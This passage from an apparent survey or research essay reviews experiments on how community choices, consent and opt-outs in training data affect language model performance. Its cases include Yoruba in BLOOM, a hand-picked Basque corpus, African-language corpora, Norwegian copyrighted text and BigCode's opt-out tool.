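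In the Habermas Machine experiments, the majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. Private writing prevents anyone from talking over others. The revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, although minorities averaged only 29% of participants. But private writing doesn't help people who lack the time to take part. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process can dominate deliberative settings. Voting platforms such as Polis reach more people, but participants exchange fewer reasons.

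To test the objection that the most vocal members decide the outcome, an organizer could give the same data decision to many separate groups whose members start with similar views. The objection would hold if the results mostly followed the preferences of whoever wrote the most, even when independent experts judged that person's arguments to be weaker.

Finally, a general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer can't identify everyone it will affect. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) notes that selecting data is harder when nobody knows what a model will be used for, and raises the question of who would act as gatekeepers. Suresh and colleagues describe a similar problem and suggest involving people in particular fields, such as health care, where they can discuss concrete uses. A Yoruba speaker choosing text for a medical assistant knows which omissions would be harmful,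 but would find it much harder to decide what to leave out if the text had to serve every possible use.

This objection is weaker when a decision affects a recognizable group in almost any use of the model. Yoruba speakers would want the filter to stop discarding good Yoruba pages whether the model serves a clinic or a school. To test whether the use affects which data people choose, an organizer could ask nurses and teachers separately to choose sources for the same Yoruba corpus. If their lists were nearly the same, the developer could involve either group without knowing how people would later use the model. If the lists differed widely, it would make more sense to hold separate data discussions for each application, after pretraining.

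## Whether community data improves language coverage

When nurses, teachers or any other group choose text for a Yoruba corpus, their choice improves coverage only if a model then handles Yoruba better than it would have with other text. BigScience's BLOOM gives some indication, but it dates from 2022 and there is no otherwise identical model trained on a different corpus to compare it with. Other experiments hold more constant, which helps separate the effects of having more text in a language, having cleaner text, and having text chosen by people who know the language.

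### BLOOM's translation scores

Le Scao and colleagues used Flores-101, a collection of the same sentences in 101 languages, to test how well BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, translates between some of its languages. The prompt gave one example translation before each sentence. They compared BLOOM with M2M-100, a model with 615 million parameters that learned to translate from sentence pairs. They scored the translations with a form of BLEU that compares pieces of words.

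| Direction | BLOOM | M2M-100 |
|---|---|---|
| English to Bengali | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| Bengali to English | 29.9 | 22.9 |
| English to Swahili | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| Swahili to English | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| English to Yoruba | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Yoruba to English | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Yoruba to Swahili | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Swahili to Yoruba | 1.3 | 1.3 |

BLOOM did well in Bengali. In Swahili, it beat M2M-100 by 7 points when translating into English but trailed by 6.4 when translating from English. Learning to understand a language seems to take less text than learning to write it, and a model translating into English can draw on what it has learned about English. The 236 MB of Swahili in ROOTS, about 0.015% of the corpus, was enough for translating into English.

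BLOOM's list of languages is a poor guide to which speakers the model serves. Yoruba is on the list, but BLOOM's Yoruba translations scored so low that they had almost nothing in common with the correct ones. BLOOM translated well from Galician, which isn't on the list, because Galician resembles Portuguese.

On the advice of language communities, BigScience expanded its language list from Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, which brought Yoruba into ROOTS. BLOOM scores only 2.6 BLEU from English to Yoruba and 4.1 in the reverse direction, so the decision can't have added more than that. Expanding the list beyond Hindi and Urdu brought in about 200 times as much Bengali text as there was Yoruba, and BLOOM learned Bengali. But a web crawl would probably have supplied Bengali anyway, so the discussion seems to have mattered most for including Yoruba, where it made the least difference to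 the model.

The amount of training data doesn't fully explain the gap between Swahili and Yoruba. ROOTS has 2.6 times as much Swahili as Yoruba, but BLOOM scored about eight times higher when translating from English into Swahili than into Yoruba. M2M-100 also failed at Yoruba, so the problem isn't unique to ROOTS. One possible reason is that people writing Yoruba online often leave out the accents that mark tone, so a model can learn spellings that the test counts as wrong.

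The prompt format may have lowered BLOOM's scores a little, since it had done poorly in Le Scao and colleagues' tests on French and Hindi. But the same format produced a score of 37.4 for Swahili to English, so it can't be the main reason for the Yoruba scores.

### Three English corpora compared

Before it built BLOOM, BigScience ran a more controlled comparison. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on C4, the Pile and OSCAR, using 112 billion tokens for each. Across 27 kinds of English task, the model trained on the Pile scored 42.79%, the C4 model 42.77% and the OSCAR model 41.72%. Random guessing would average 33.3%.

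The researchers concluded that combining web text with selected high-quality sources works better than web text alone. The Pile's lead over OSCAR fits this conclusion, but C4 is also only web text, and it finished just 0.02 points behind the Pile. A simpler reading is that filtering a crawl well matters more than adding other sources. The researchers attributed the weak results of a larger model they had trained on OSCAR to the low quality of its English text.

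Other decisions in the same experiments had larger effects. With OSCAR as the training data, changing how the model tracks word order raised its score by two points, nearly twice the gap between the best and worst corpora. Replacing English text with the same number of tokens from a mix of 13 languages lowered the English score from 41.72% to 38.55%. So for English speakers, BigScience's decision to build a multilingual model probably mattered more than which of these corpora it used for English.

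The experiment kept the amount of text constant, so the differences come from its quality and kind. But developers had assembled all three corpora without public deliberation. The researchers also compared them only in English, which has plenty of good text, so the results can't show how much careful selection would help a language with little text.

### A hand-picked corpus in Basque

Basque is a better case because it has far less text online and a team of its speakers has tried choosing the sources by hand. In *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?*, Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022) selected 33 websites with good Basque writing, mostly local and national news, and wrote programs to extract their text. They compared the resulting corpus, EusCrawl, with Basque Wikipedia and with the Basque parts of mC4 and CC100, another multilingual corpus filtered from Common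 Crawl.

Native speakers rated the quality of 100 documents from each of three corpora, EusCrawl, mC4 and CC100, in random order and without knowing which corpus each document came from. The researchers then trained the same type of model on each corpus for the same number of steps and tested the models on five tasks: identifying a text's topic, its sentiment, its stance on vaccines, the names it mentions, and the passage that answers a question.

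| Corpus | Tokens | Documents rated high quality | Average score on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EusCrawl | 423 million | 66% | 66.5 |
| CC100 | 416 million | Under 33% | 67.9 |
| mC4 | 1,004 million | Under 33% | 67.2 |
| Wikipedia | 66 million | Not rated | 58.9 |

EusCrawl and CC100 are almost the same size, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of quality. Speakers gave high ratings to twice as many documents from EusCrawl as from CC100, but the model trained on EusCrawl scored 1.4 points lower. Most of that deficit comes from the vaccine test, where scores varied by several points between repeat runs. Without that test, the two are effectively tied, with averages of 69.0 for CC100 and 68.8 for EusCrawl.

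Artetxe and colleagues suggest that EusCrawl's focus on news put it at a disadvantage on the sentiment and vaccine tests, which use tweets. If so, the speakers' selection improved the text but narrowed its range. A group choosing sources together could easily do the same, because people who care about a language tend to admire its newspapers more than its social media posts.

The results on the amount of text are mixed. The model trained on Wikipedia did much worse than the others. EusCrawl includes Wikipedia, and adding its other sites raised the score by 7.6 points, a gain that reflects both more text and more varied text. But mC4 has over twice as many tokens as CC100 and scored no better. Perhaps most of the extra text was low quality, or about 400 million tokens were enough for these tests. Training a larger model on EusCrawl added 2.5 points, more than switching between any of the three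 large corpora did.

Choosing sites locally turned up text that the automatic method had missed. Much of the content of the 33 sites was absent from mC4 and CC100, partly because Common Crawl doesn't visit every page and partly because the filters discarded good pages. But the missing pages made no visible difference on these tests.

The tests only had the models classify or locate text, not write it. A model can learn to recognize a news topic from garbled pages, but it might reproduce the garbling when writing a letter in Basque. Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge that data quality could matter more for writing. The speakers who rated EusCrawl highly may therefore have recognized an advantage that the tests didn't measure.

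### Auditing and cleaning African text

Experiments on African languages have had less uniform results. After Kreutzer and colleagues audited multilingual corpora, Oladipo, Adeyemi and colleagues examined mC4's sources for 13 languages in *Better Quality Pre-training Data and T5 Models for African Languages* (2023). They then built a cleaner corpus, WURA, which covers 16 African languages and four widely spoken ones. The model they trained on WURA beat existing models on four kinds of task. It was more than twice as effective as mT5, which Google had trained on mC4, at answering questions from documents in another language.

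Oladipo and colleagues credit the quality of the data for the gain, but the data's sources and the number of languages also changed. *Scaling Pre-training Data & Language Models for African Languages* (Oladipo, 2024) describes building WURA by filtering the existing crawl, crawling new websites and adding existing datasets. The model also concentrated on 20 languages, whereas mT5 covered about a hundred, and this narrower focus could produce a large gain even with uncleaned text. Isolating the audit's effect would require training identical models on equal amounts of mC4 and WURA text in the same languages.

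A later test found a smaller advantage. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026) compares models on writing isiXhosa headlines, using a score for how many short strings of letters match the real headline. The WURA model scored 14.9 and a larger version of mT5 scored 12.7, a difference of far less than a factor of two.

Lombard and colleagues also ran WURA and mC4 through the same automatic filters, which kept 88% of WURA's words and 82% of mC4's. By this measure, the audit made the text only slightly cleaner. But the filters kept 96% of CulturaX, which another program had already cleaned, and only 73% of NCHLT Text, a curated collection that South Africa built through national language projects. Such filters partly favor text that resembles what other filters let through, so they are a poor substitute for human review.

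Two experiments changed little or nothing except how the text was cleaned. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) compared models trained on raw and filtered versions of Wikipedia by testing how well they sorted news articles by topic. Filtering raised the score in six of 11 African languages, lowered it in two and left three unchanged. Most changes were 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest was in Oromo, where the score rose from 0.67 to 0.82, but the raw-text results varied so much between runs that one or two failed runs could explain the gain.

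Cleaning mattered much more in translation. *AfroMT* (2021) trained one English–Zulu model on text cleaned roughly as in Masakhane's 2020 study, and another on text cleaned more thoroughly. The more thorough cleaning raised BLEU from 27.6 to 34.8. A third model, trained on the original noisy text, scored highest at 38.6, but only because that text contained some of the test sentences.

These results may differ because a messy Wikipedia page still contains real Oromo sentences that a model can learn from, whereas a model trained on an English sentence paired with the wrong Zulu one learns a false translation. A community with limited time would therefore probably improve a model more by checking translations than by tidying ordinary web pages.

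### WURA and translated English in Lugha-Llama

Recent projects on African languages usually continue pretraining an existing model on new text rather than train one from scratch. This takes far less compute and keeps most of the model's existing abilities. It also makes experiments cleaner, because a team can start from the same model each time and change only the text.

In *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 10 billion tokens from WURA. They tested it on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 16 African languages, and its average score rose from 30.0% to 33.2%. The gain was confined to languages in WURA. The average rose from 30.6% to 35.4% across the 11 tested languages that WURA includes, but fell from 28.8% to 28.2% across the five it leaves out (Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof).

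The team then replaced 40% of the African text with educational web pages in English. The average on the exam questions rose again, to 34.3%, although the model was trained on far less African text. But on AfriQA, a test of finding answers to questions in African languages, the score fell from 34.2 to 30.3. Replacing 40% with mathematical pages instead raised the AfriQA score to 37.7. The test has little to do with mathematics, so part of these differences may be chance.

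To find out why the English pages helped, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o translate some of them into Swahili. They then continued training Llama on four mixes of a billion tokens each.

| Training text | Score on exam questions in Swahili |
|---|---|
| WURA's Swahili only | 41.0% |
| 60% WURA's Swahili, 40% English educational pages | 42.6% |
| 60% WURA's Swahili, 40% educational pages translated into Swahili | 46.0% |
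| Translated educational pages only | 43.8% |

Training a model only on machine translations of English web pages into Swahili worked better than training it on text that Swahili writers had produced and researchers had audited. The amount of training was the same, although there were so few translated pages that each was repeated about five times. Buzaaba and colleagues conclude that the English pages helped more because of their content than because of their language, and that good Swahili text on the same subjects is scarce.

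The results also depend on the test. The scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which implies 500 questions, so the gap between the best mix and WURA alone is 25 questions. The questions are translated from an American test, and Buzaaba and colleagues note that some of its subjects lean toward Western knowledge. English educational pages are well suited to teaching a model that material. Local text might well have led to higher scores on questions about Swahili proverbs or Tanzanian law.

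The best mix contained both local and machine-translated pages, which suggests that they contribute different things. The local pages show how people write Swahili, while the translated ones supply facts that few people have yet written down in it. If a community had rejected machine translation on principle, its model would have scored five points lower on this test than the best mix. Relying entirely on translation would have lowered the score by about two points.

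The company Cohere post-trained Aya-101, a 13-billion-parameter model for 101 languages, on example instructions. Volunteer speakers wrote some of them, and software translated many more. Buzaaba and colleagues measured Aya-101's average on AfriMMLU at 31.6%, a little above Llama 3.1 before Llama's training on African languages, although Aya-101 was far behind Llama in English (42.6% to 61.4%). The effort to cover more languages thus seems to have helped African speakers more than the model's general ability would predict. We can't tell from these scores how much the volunteers contributed, because the model was trained on their instructions and the translated ones together.

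### What happens when developers add a language

BigScience opened the choice of languages to its participants, and a recent experiment directly tests the effect of that choice. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued training Qwen 3.5, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on text in 20 African languages, then repeated the training with 30 more added. Standard tests covered five of the added languages, the same five that WURA had left out.

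| Version of the model | Average on the original 20 languages | Average on five of the added languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before any African training | 46.0 | 32.3 |
| Trained on 20 African languages | 58.3 | 32.0 |
| Trained on 50 African languages | 58.3 | 48.6 |

Training on 20 languages did not improve performance on the other five. Adding those five to the training data raised their average score by more than half without reducing performance on the original 20. This is the strongest evidence that a decision about which languages to include can change a model. ROOTS also includes four of the five (Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof), which were added when its selection of Swahili was broadened to other languages, but it contains only about 11 MB of text in the four combined.

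AfriqueLLM may have succeeded in Yoruba where BLOOM failed largely because Yoruba made up more of its training data. Yu and colleagues repeated their 258 million tokens of Yoruba until the language made up about 4% of the main training mix. Yoruba's share of ROOTS was under 0.006%. BigScience's participants had persuaded the project to include Yoruba, but to give it similar weight they would also have had to argue for repeating its text hundreds of times as often, which was impractical with so little of it, or for adapting a model separately.

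Yu and colleagues picked the original 20 languages because those had the most text available. A meeting of speakers might have chosen languages by how many people lacked a good model, or by what nurses and teachers need. Training on that list would have produced a different model, and the experiment suggests that the languages left out would have gained almost nothing. Choosing the languages is so far the clearest way a discussion could change coverage, provided that the developer also finds enough text.

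### Text in the language and text about everything else

Yu and colleagues also varied the kinds of training text. They trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model mostly on African-language web text, then tried adding code, mathematics and documents translated by GPT-4.1. In the table, a program scores translation quality by predicting human judgments, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

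| Version of the model | Translation quality | Mathematics | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before African training | 52.5 | 24.1% | 48.2% |
| With African-language text | 65.8 | 23.8% | 46.7% |
| With the added material as well | 66.2 | 30.9% | 48.5% |

African-language text greatly improved translation but slightly lowered scores in mathematics and on exam questions. Adding more general material reversed those losses, though the increase in exam scores was too small to mean much. When the researchers tested the translated documents separately in the smaller version of Gemma, each score changed by less than a point. The documents made up only about 1% of that training mix, compared with 40% in the Swahili experiment, so the two results could both be right.

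The choice of starting model had an effect of similar size. Trained on the same data, Llama 3.1 averaged 49.4 across seven African-language tests and Qwen 3 averaged 59.1, although both have about 8 billion parameters. A Llama model trained on WURA alone averaged 45.9, only 3.5 points less than one trained on the larger AfriqueLLM mix. Llama started from 35.3, so training on WURA alone produced three quarters of the gain seen with the larger mix. The comparison isn't exact, because Yu and colleagues also trained for more than twice as many tokens.

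These improvements may make models worse for speakers of other languages. After training on African-language text, Llama's average score in English and French fell by about a tenth, while Qwen's fell by less than 2%. A group deciding how much African-language text to add would want to know about this loss, but its size depended mostly on an engineering choice outside the group's control.

Lombard and colleagues trained MzansiLM from scratch on all 11 of South Africa's official written languages. Afrikaans and English supply 84% of its training text, while isiNdebele supplies 0.02%. To even out the distribution, the team tried capping Afrikaans and English at a quarter of the corpus each, but test results got worse, so they went back to the natural distribution.

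Capping rebalances the corpus but also removes text from it. The other nine languages had about 594 million tokens. If the team didn't repeat any text, making those languages half of the corpus would have shrunk the total from 3.8 billion tokens to about 1.2 billion. The worse results might come from losing two thirds of the text rather than from balancing the languages. AfriqueLLM avoided this problem by repeating text in the scarcer languages and starting from a model that had already been trained extensively.

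After training on 3,859 examples of turning facts into isiXhosa sentences, the 125-million-parameter MzansiLM scored 20.7 BLEU, compared with 8.9 for Aya-101, which is about 100 times larger. But it scored less than half as much as Aya-101 on the headline test and did little better than guessing on reasoning tests. A community with one specific use in mind may benefit more from a few thousand good examples than from taking part in a discussion about the pretraining corpus.

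### Who chooses the tests

Most of these results depend on tests that people from the language communities helped to make. For *IrokoBench* (2024), which includes AfriMMLU, the organizers recruited a coordinator for each of 16 African languages, and the coordinators recruited professional translators. The coordinators corrected poor sentences, and the translators were paid only after this check. Ewe, Lingala and Wolof translators worked from French, so their exam questions had been translated twice.

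The coordinators controlled the quality of the language but not the subjects, because the questions came from existing tests. Yu and colleagues chose their data mix by comparing scores in translation, mathematics, logical inference and exam knowledge, so a model getting better at telling folk tales or explaining land disputes would not have affected their choice.

A newer test, Cohere Labs' *NILEAGI-SUB*, has 2,569 multiple-choice questions in Swahili, arranged by school grade from Standard 3 to Form 4. A Swahili expert checked the grade levels. The test compares eight models, including some adapted to African languages and both regional and global versions of Cohere's small Tiny Aya model. Comparing the Tiny Aya versions is useful because they are more similar to each other than Llama and BLOOM are, though they may still differ in more than their data.

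Many languages have almost no tests of model performance. None of the task datasets that Lombard and colleagues used to adapt MzansiLM were in isiNdebele, siSwati, Tshivenda or Xitsonga, so a model could get better or worse in these languages without any change in its scores. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) links models' performance in African languages to government policy on which languages schools and officials use. If a state conducts its business only in English or French, there will be little text in other languages for a community to choose from.

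Commercial models complicate the case for community data. Yu and colleagues write that open models lag behind commercial ones, most of all in African languages. They chose GPT-4.1 as their translator because it had done well on African-language tests, and Buzaaba and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's Swahili in the same way. OpenAI had therefore reached useful coverage of these languages without any known public deliberation over its pretraining data. Its training text might include datasets that Masakhane or other communities published, but outsiders can't tell how much those datasets contributed.

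A model can handle a language well in some tasks and poorly in others. *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) tested models on correcting faulty Hausa. GPT-5.1, a leading commercial model at the time, scored about the same as leaving the text unchanged. M2M-100, the old translation model that had competed with BLOOM, and models pretrained specifically on African languages did better. Correcting spelling is a narrow task, and newer commercial models may have caught up. But a Hausa-speaking editor would quickly notice this weakness in GPT-5.1, while a test based only on exam questions would probably have missed it.

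## What consent and licensing decisions cost a model

Communities and rights-holders also decide what to keep out of a corpus. BigScience asked some publishers for permission, and licenses such as Te Hiku Media's restrict who may train on a community's recordings. Researchers can test the effect of withholding text more easily than the effect of choosing it, because the disputed text already exists and they can train models with and without it.

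### Websites that opt out of crawling

Many websites have a file called robots.txt, which lists crawlers the owner doesn't want on the site. Common Crawl obeys this file when it visits, but its archive keeps pages from earlier visits even if the owner blocks crawlers later. Since mid-2023 many owners have blocked AI crawlers, so the archive holds a lot of text that they would now withhold.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how a model's performance changes when its training data excludes sites that block AI crawlers. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and removed every page from sites that blocked these crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8%. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full corpus and the other using the filtered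 corpus. They call the difference in performance between two such models the data compliance gap.

Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the compliant model 42.8%. The compliant model's lead comes entirely from one test, WinoGrande, where it scored 5.3 points higher. On the other nine, it averaged 0.3 points lower. Each score comes from a single training run, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

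A third model was also trained without the sites of 1,158 news publishers, which made up another 4% of the tokens. Its average score was about the same as the compliant model's. One reason is that other sites copy news articles. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a page from the *New York Times* site, and in the compliant corpus 0.267% still did. Fan and colleagues read some of the matches and found that many were republished articles. Copies of a publisher's articles therefore often remain in the corpus after an opt-out removes its website.

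The compliant model was noticeably further behind on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims that people had written to fool a model. To study specialist fields, Fan and colleagues took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion. In some versions, they put back the text of major sites that had opted out. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

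| Text in the last stage of training | Biomedical research | Public health and science | Reuters news | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant text only | 61.4 | 44.5 | 65.1 | 90.0 |
| With blocked news sites | 61.2 | 44.7 | 64.6 | 90.2 |
| With blocked medical sites | 63.0 | 46.9 | 65.1 | 90.0 |
| With blocked math and science sites | 61.6 | 45.6 | 65.3 | 90.0 |

Text from the medical sites, which include WebMD and the research publisher BioMed Central, raised the two medical scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points. It made up only around 0.2% of the text in this stage, with about 10 billion tokens compared with 4.5 trillion in the compliant corpus. The evidence for a medical gap is fairly weak, because in a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion training tokens in total, the same text lowered one score by 0.4 points and raised the other by 0.6.

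Compliance may also reduce performance more in larger models than in these small ones. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about *New York Times* articles, the model trained on the full corpus scored 28.9% and the compliant one 27.5%, when guessing would get 25%. GPT-4o scored 89.8%. Because the full-corpus model scored only slightly above chance, leaving the articles out of training couldn't lower the score much. Fan and colleagues say the gap at larger sizes is an open question.

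### How an average can hide a large loss

An opt-out that removes a small share of a corpus can remove most of its documents on a particular subject. Suppose a medical publisher owns 100 of the 10,000 documents in a corpus, including 90 of the 150 about kidney disease. If the publisher opts out, the corpus loses 1% of its documents but 60% of those about kidney disease.

Now suppose a general test has 1,000 questions, 15 of them about kidney disease, and that the model's accuracy on those 15 falls from 80% to 60%. It gets 9 right instead of 12. If nothing else changes, the effect on the whole test is

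change in overall score = share of questions on the subject × change on that subject = 0.015 × 20 points = 0.3 points

A developer who saw only the overall score would reasonably attribute this to chance, but a kidney specialist using the model would probably notice it.

How far accuracy falls depends on what the other 60 documents contain. If they repeat the publisher's facts, accuracy may fall very little. But if only the publisher's 90 documents report certain trials, the model can't learn about those trials by training more on the other 60.

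An average score can also hide a loss in one language. If every Norwegian newspaper withdrew its articles from the training data, a model's average score across a hundred languages would hardly change, but the model could get worse for Norwegian speakers.

### Norwegian newspapers and books

In late 2023, organizations representing Norwegian rights-holders told the government that they wanted compensation if developers trained language models on their material. The culture ministry asked the National Library to find out how valuable the material was for training models. In its letter, which NorwAI's *The project "MIMIR" on copyrighted content* quotes, the ministry invited authors' and publishers' organizations to follow the project and asked the library to consider a compensation scheme based on the results.

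de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, describe the experiment, for which the rights-holders agreed to let researchers use their texts. The team built a base corpus of 40 billion words without the publishers' protected books and newspapers, and an extended corpus of 82 billion words with them. It trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each from scratch, for the same number of steps. It then repeated both runs starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. The tests covered 28 tasks in Norwegian, including translation, summarization and answering questions.

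Among the models trained from scratch, the extended one scored 6.73% higher than the base one on average. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of copyrighted text. The protected books and newspapers come to about 26 billion words, but the extended corpus is 42 billion words larger than the base one, because the team added text in other languages to keep the proportions constant. The base model was also trained on its smaller corpus about three times over, while the extended model was trained on its corpus about twice.

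To compare kinds of text, the team trained the base model for another 10,000 steps (about 16% more training) on different parts of the protected material.

| Text added to the base model | Words (billions) | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
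| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.40% |

Training on newspapers alone produced almost all of the gain. Some of that gain may come from the extra training itself, since the base model used for comparison had none. But the fiction model was trained for the same number of extra steps and got worse, so the kind of text also mattered. None of the tests covered plot or creative writing, so the results don't show that fiction is worthless to a model. The fiction model did produce the most varied text.

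For the two models that started from Mistral 7B, the protected text made very little difference. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral 7B had already been trained on so much text that more added little, or that its undisclosed training data already included similar material. If the second explanation is right, a Norwegian developer could get much of the benefit of protected text without paying for it by starting from a model already trained on such text, though that model's developer may not have paid for it either.

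The team had planned to release the base corpus, which included some newspaper text under older agreements, along with its models. After seeing the findings, some rights-holders demanded a new interpretation of those agreements, and the team had to remove about 1 billion words of newspapers, or 2.5% of the corpus. It trained new models on what was left, and they performed about as well as the originals, even though adding 9 billion words of newspapers had seemed to help a great deal.

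The findings then became part of a negotiation. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright protected material* (2026), between the National Library of Norway and an organization that licenses texts for rights-holders, states that the Mímir project had established the "substantial value" of protected material, and gives this as the basis for the terms. Under a deal from December 2025, the library may train and publish models using press articles that are at least a year old when the model comes out. The deal also sets the models' license, which restricts some uses, and rights-holders receive payment.

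The National Library of Norway predicts in its *Årsrapport 2025* (2026) that the agreement will make its models perform far better. The experiment supports this prediction for models trained from scratch, but not for those built on an existing model such as Mistral 7B. The library could have used the second result to argue for a lower price. Norway is the clearest case here of an ablation influencing a decision about data, but organizations reached that decision by bargaining, without public deliberation.

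### Apertus and retroactive opt-outs

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), a Swiss team that included several of Fan's co-authors, applied the opt-out rule to a full-scale model, Apertus. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed to two large web corpora and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. They then downloaded each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted the blocked pages from all their crawls back to 2013, including pages collected when the owner still allowed it. If they couldn't find a file, they treated the site's text as usable.

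The rule removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. The developers set the rule themselves, but it applied choices that website owners had made.

The table compares Apertus with models of similar size available in 2025. The columns average scores on six tests of language understanding and seven of factual knowledge, some of them multilingual.

| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge |
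|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 |

The smaller Apertus kept up with its rivals, so honoring opt-outs doesn't prevent a developer from building a competitive model of that size. The larger one was 8 to 14 points behind its rivals on facts. We would expect opt-outs to cause such a loss if large models learn more from rare text, but there are other explanations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the large model's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, too low. In several languages, they also removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. To find out how much of the gap the opt-outs caused, they would have to train a second 70-billion-parameter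 model with the blocked pages included.

Some developers have gone further and used only text whose license or age clearly permits it. The Common Pile dataset contains 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports that 7-billion-parameter models trained on it performed comparably to Llama 1 and 2 models trained with a similar budget. The Llama models date from 2023, and this comparison is also between different training recipes, so it shows that the strict rule is feasible but not how much performance is lost by following it.

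### BigCode's opt-out for programmers

BigCode is a research collaboration that Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow launched in 2022, inspired by BigScience. It built The Stack, a corpus of public code from the website GitHub, and trained the StarCoder models on it. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) explains how programmers could withdraw their work. They entered their username in a tool called "Am I in The Stack" to see which of their repositories (project folders) were in the corpus, and could request removal in two clicks. BigCode then left those repositories out of later versions of the corpus.

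Very few people opted out. *SantaCoder* (2023), a report on BigCode's first model, counts nine opt-out requests by the end of October 2022. They covered 299 repositories, of which only 138 were in the corpus because the others didn't have a suitable license. By the time BigCode prepared the data for StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues report in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) that they removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organizations. That came to 22,066 files out of roughly 654 million, or about one in 30,000, while a virus scan removed more than twice as many.

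BigCode didn't train a model with the opted-out files to measure the difference, but it would almost certainly have been too small to detect. A mistake had a much larger effect. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) disclose in *StarCoder* that human error left the programming language Swift out of the first StarCoder's training data. StarCoder2's training data has about 7.2 million Swift files, over 300 times as many files as the opt-outs removed.

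Many programmers had probably never heard of the tool, so the low number of requests doesn't show that nearly all of them agreed. BigCode held interviews and workshops with about 50 people, mostly researchers and software engineers in North America and Europe. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their openly licensed code, and nobody interviewed wanted to opt out. Among those who did opt out, some objected to having to ask, and others thought it unfair to use their code without paying. Their requests may not have removed all of their code, because other people can copy openly licensed code into their own repositories.

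The opt-out tool launched in November 2022 and the consultation took place between January and March 2023, so the consultation can't have been the source of the rule. BigCode's organizers set the policy with advice from a working group on law, ethics and governance. Their most important choice was to include code unless its author opted out. If they had asked programmers to opt in and equally few had responded, they would have had almost no corpus.

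Rules about licenses also affect far more code than individual requests do. The first version of The Stack contained only code under permissive licenses, which allow reuse with few conditions. BigCode added files with no license to the second version, but excluded code under licenses like the GPL, partly because it was unsure how programmers felt about training on it. ROOTS had kept only GPL code because of a bug. BigCode didn't report a test of how its choice affected the model.

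### Who sets the rules

With web opt-outs, each website owner decides alone, often with little thought. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) describes how an owner may write a robots.txt file, copy one, switch on a setting or choose a platform that supplies one. It cites an estimate that website software and search-optimization tools generate at least 10% of these files. A company that makes these tools could therefore withdraw more text by changing its default settings than any group of owners could by meeting to discuss the question.

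Site owners who block crawlers also differ from those who don't. An audit of three training corpora, cited in the same paper, found restrictions on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Another study cited there found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Honoring opt-outs could therefore make the news in a corpus less reliable, unless the developer filters out the misinformation or other sites republish the reputable reporting.

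Some publishers use these blocks to bargain for licensing deals. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that some news outlets blocked all the popular AI crawlers except one, which they allowed because of a licensing agreement. The company with the agreement can still train on their text, while developers who rely on Common Crawl may have to do without it.

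None of the rules tested here came from a public deliberation. The consent assemblies proposed by Kyi and colleagues could produce such rules, and their members could discuss the results of these experiments. They might decide to let news sites withdraw freely, since this seems to have almost no effect on a small model's performance, but try to negotiate a license with medical publishers. They might also refuse to use anyone's text without permission, however much worse the model performs as a result.

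## Whether the choice of training data changes a model's values

A model trained without a newspaper's articles may lack the newspaper's outlook as well as its facts. In the experiments on coverage and consent, researchers mostly measured how many questions a model answered correctly. Many questions about values have no correct answer, so researchers instead measure, for example, which side of a policy dispute a model takes or how often it picks a stereotype.

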